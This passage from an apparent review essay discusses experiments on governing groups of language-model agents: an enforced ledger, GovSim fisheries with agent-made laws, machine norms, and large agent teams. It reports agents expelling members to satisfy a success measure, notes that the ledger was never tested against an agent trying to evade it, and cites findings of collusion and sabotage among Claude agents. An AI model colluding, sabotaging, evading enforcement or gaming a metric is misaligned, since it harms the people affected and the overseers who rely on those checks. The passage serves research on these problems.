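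When the tribunal could not read physical evidence, it blamed innocents in 60 of 102 cases if it could consult the inhabitants' beliefs, and left all 102 unexplained if it could not. The beliefs helped only after the researchers added a truthful eyewitness to each act of sabotage where possible. The tribunal then named the right saboteur in 16 of 107 cases, up from none. The reliability of the verdicts thus depended on the rules of evidence, although the inhabitants stayed the same.

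One objection is that the five properties held only because the researchers wrote software to enforce them. This is regimentation, like a metro barrier that works the same way for every passenger. Marsden and colleagues reply that databases are also designed to stay consistent, and that the useful question is whether they do so under load. They count a property as tested only if something challenged it. By that standard, the ban on false completion claims was untested, because nobody made one.

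The language-model agents also tested the ledger much less than the original programs did. All 5,455 refused attempts came from the programs, and no agent had a reason to look for a way around the ledger. The study is therefore good evidence that the ledger withstands confused agents, but it does not show that it would withstand a capable agent trying to get past it.

Outcomes that the ledger did not enforce depended on which programs inhabited the settlement. The settlement missed its weekly water target with the intact programs and did worse with the programs that had lost their filter, because those drew less water.

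### Fishing communities with and without laws

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource and the software enforces none of the outcomes that the researchers measure. In the fishing version, agents repeatedly decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. A run lasts up to 12 simulated months but ends early if the fish run out.

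Only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study in which agents had unequal powers, attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of fishing. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger closed models survived more often. Marsden and colleagues see GovSim as complementing their own experiment. In the settlement, the enforced properties still held when the model changed, whereas in GovSim the survival of the fish depended on which model the agents used. This pattern is plausible, but the two worlds differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled one.

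Letting agents punish one another does not necessarily solve the problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could contribute to a public good and pay to punish those who did not. Models built for extended reasoning more often avoided paying to punish and let others contribute, which lowered payoffs for the whole group. This is the familiar difficulty of giving enforcers a motive to punish.

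A newer version lets the agents make binding laws. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents proposed laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law on a copy of the fishery and reported its effects before the agents voted. Laws that won a majority took effect automatically and stayed in force.

The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the agents can catch 50 fish every round without depleting the stock. Each agent needs 7, so the group needs 35. An agent that catches too little uses up its savings and then drops out for good. Rehm ran eight models five times each in three settings and counted a run as successful if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent dropped out from poverty.

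| Setting | Sustainable catch at the final capacity | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abundant** | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Tight** | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Scarce** | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the abundant setting is uncertain, because its *p*-value rose from 0.035 to 0.211 after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. In the other two settings, the power to legislate made no significant difference.

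In the scarce setting, the lake can eventually feed only four agents, so a community without savings must remove a member or let one starve. The agents often drafted laws to remove someone. Across all three settings, 16.9% of their proposals would have removed an agent named in the software's report, but only 1.6% of these passed. Rehm then took one such law and changed only its timing. Support was 8% when the law would remove an agent immediately and that agent was named in the report. It rose to 55% when the law would remove an agent only in a future crisis, so nobody was named. Showing voters the full program did not close this gap.

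Letting the agents reason at greater length raised success in the scarce setting from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. Giving the community a treasury of 100 units that it could distribute by law raised success by the same amount. All 11 successes with longer reasoning involved removing members, whereas 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five agents. The measure counts starvation as failure but not exile, so a law can satisfy it by expelling the members it was meant to protect, just as the trains satisfied the safety requirement by never moving. A designer who wants everyone to stay has to require that separately.

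### Does the idea of a norm fit language models?

In research on normative multi-agent systems, the usual definition of norm emergence is that a set share of the population, anywhere from 35% to 100%, has adopted a behaviour through a specified mechanism such as learning or punishment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that this definition cannot be applied to language models because it "presupposes a designed cognitive mechanism in the agents". Experimenters who build their own agents can specify the mechanism, but in a language model it may be unknown.

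Anagnou and Salge propose identifying norms from behaviour alone. They count a group's pattern of behaviour as a norm if it meets two conditions. First, the agents maintain the pattern by affecting a *stake*, which is something the other agents act as if they care about. Second, similar groups can settle on different patterns. A researcher can test the first condition by removing the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another and checking whether the pattern disappears. The researcher can test the second by running the system many times and checking whether different patterns emerge.

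One of their examples is a naming game with 24 language-model agents. Two agents at a time each pick a name from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the names match and losing 50 if they don't. The population settles on one name, and different runs can produce different names, so the shared name counts as a norm. But a later study's simulations, based on the models' choices, suggest that above a certain population size, every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. The shared word would then not be a norm, because the models' built-in preferences determine it.

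Under this definition, obeying the governance graph would not be a norm, because software, not the other firm, imposes the fines. Market division probably would not be one either, because production costs seem to determine which firm takes which product. Lin and colleagues found the same division in all ten runs they reported for that setting. The definition is useful for finding patterns that agents develop on their own, but it doesn't address whether a written rule prevents collisions.

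The objection is therefore weak when applied to legislated norms. An explicit rule that agents can break is a norm whatever happens inside the agents, and a guard blocks a forbidden transfer regardless of why the agent attempted it. The settlement experiment supports this, since the ledger worked equally well with a language model that had nothing in common with the original programs.

The objection is stronger against sanctions, which work only if agents try to avoid them. In the market experiment, each firm had instructions to maximise its profit, and fines reduced that profit. Anagnou and Salge point out that experimenters regularly give agents something to gain or lose in this way, so the results do not show which outcomes language models pursue when nobody gives them a score. Their example is a purchasing agent that should "get a good deal" but also tries to be helpful to the supplier's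 agent. It is unknown how large a fine would deter such an agent.

Rehm's results suggest that the answer may depend heavily on wording. In one test, a single sentence about how to approach the decision could move agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. If wording can change an agent's priorities this much, a designer cannot calculate a sufficient sanction once and rely on it. The market experiment thus supports institutional design for agents with an explicit score, but provides little evidence about agents without one. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing the same agents with and without explicit payoffs, and measuring what they do after a sanction, since a model may apologise and then behave as before.

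### Large teams of agents

AI companies already run much larger groups of agents than these experiments used. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a shared database and several layers of safety controls. The work took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so accepting the result does not require trusting each agent.

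The agents in that team also share a goal, which makes their situation easier than that of rival firms. The team would not count as a society under the criteria in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which require large numbers of autonomous members with their own objectives, common rules and sustained interaction. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue that no group of AI agents yet meets all these criteria. Their paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments.

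Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and response, but they do worse as long-lived peers with different goals and nobody in charge. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to unwanted global outcomes. The paper supports the claim that checking agents one at a time is not enough, which is the first step of the argument for institutional design, but it does not show which institution would help.

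*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) proposes sixteen kinds of institution for agents that meet on the open internet, derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs. Ruan compared this list with public documentation of OpenClaw, a network of independently run agents, and found at most 19% of the required functions in place. No experiment has yet tested whether adding the missing functions would change how the agents behave.
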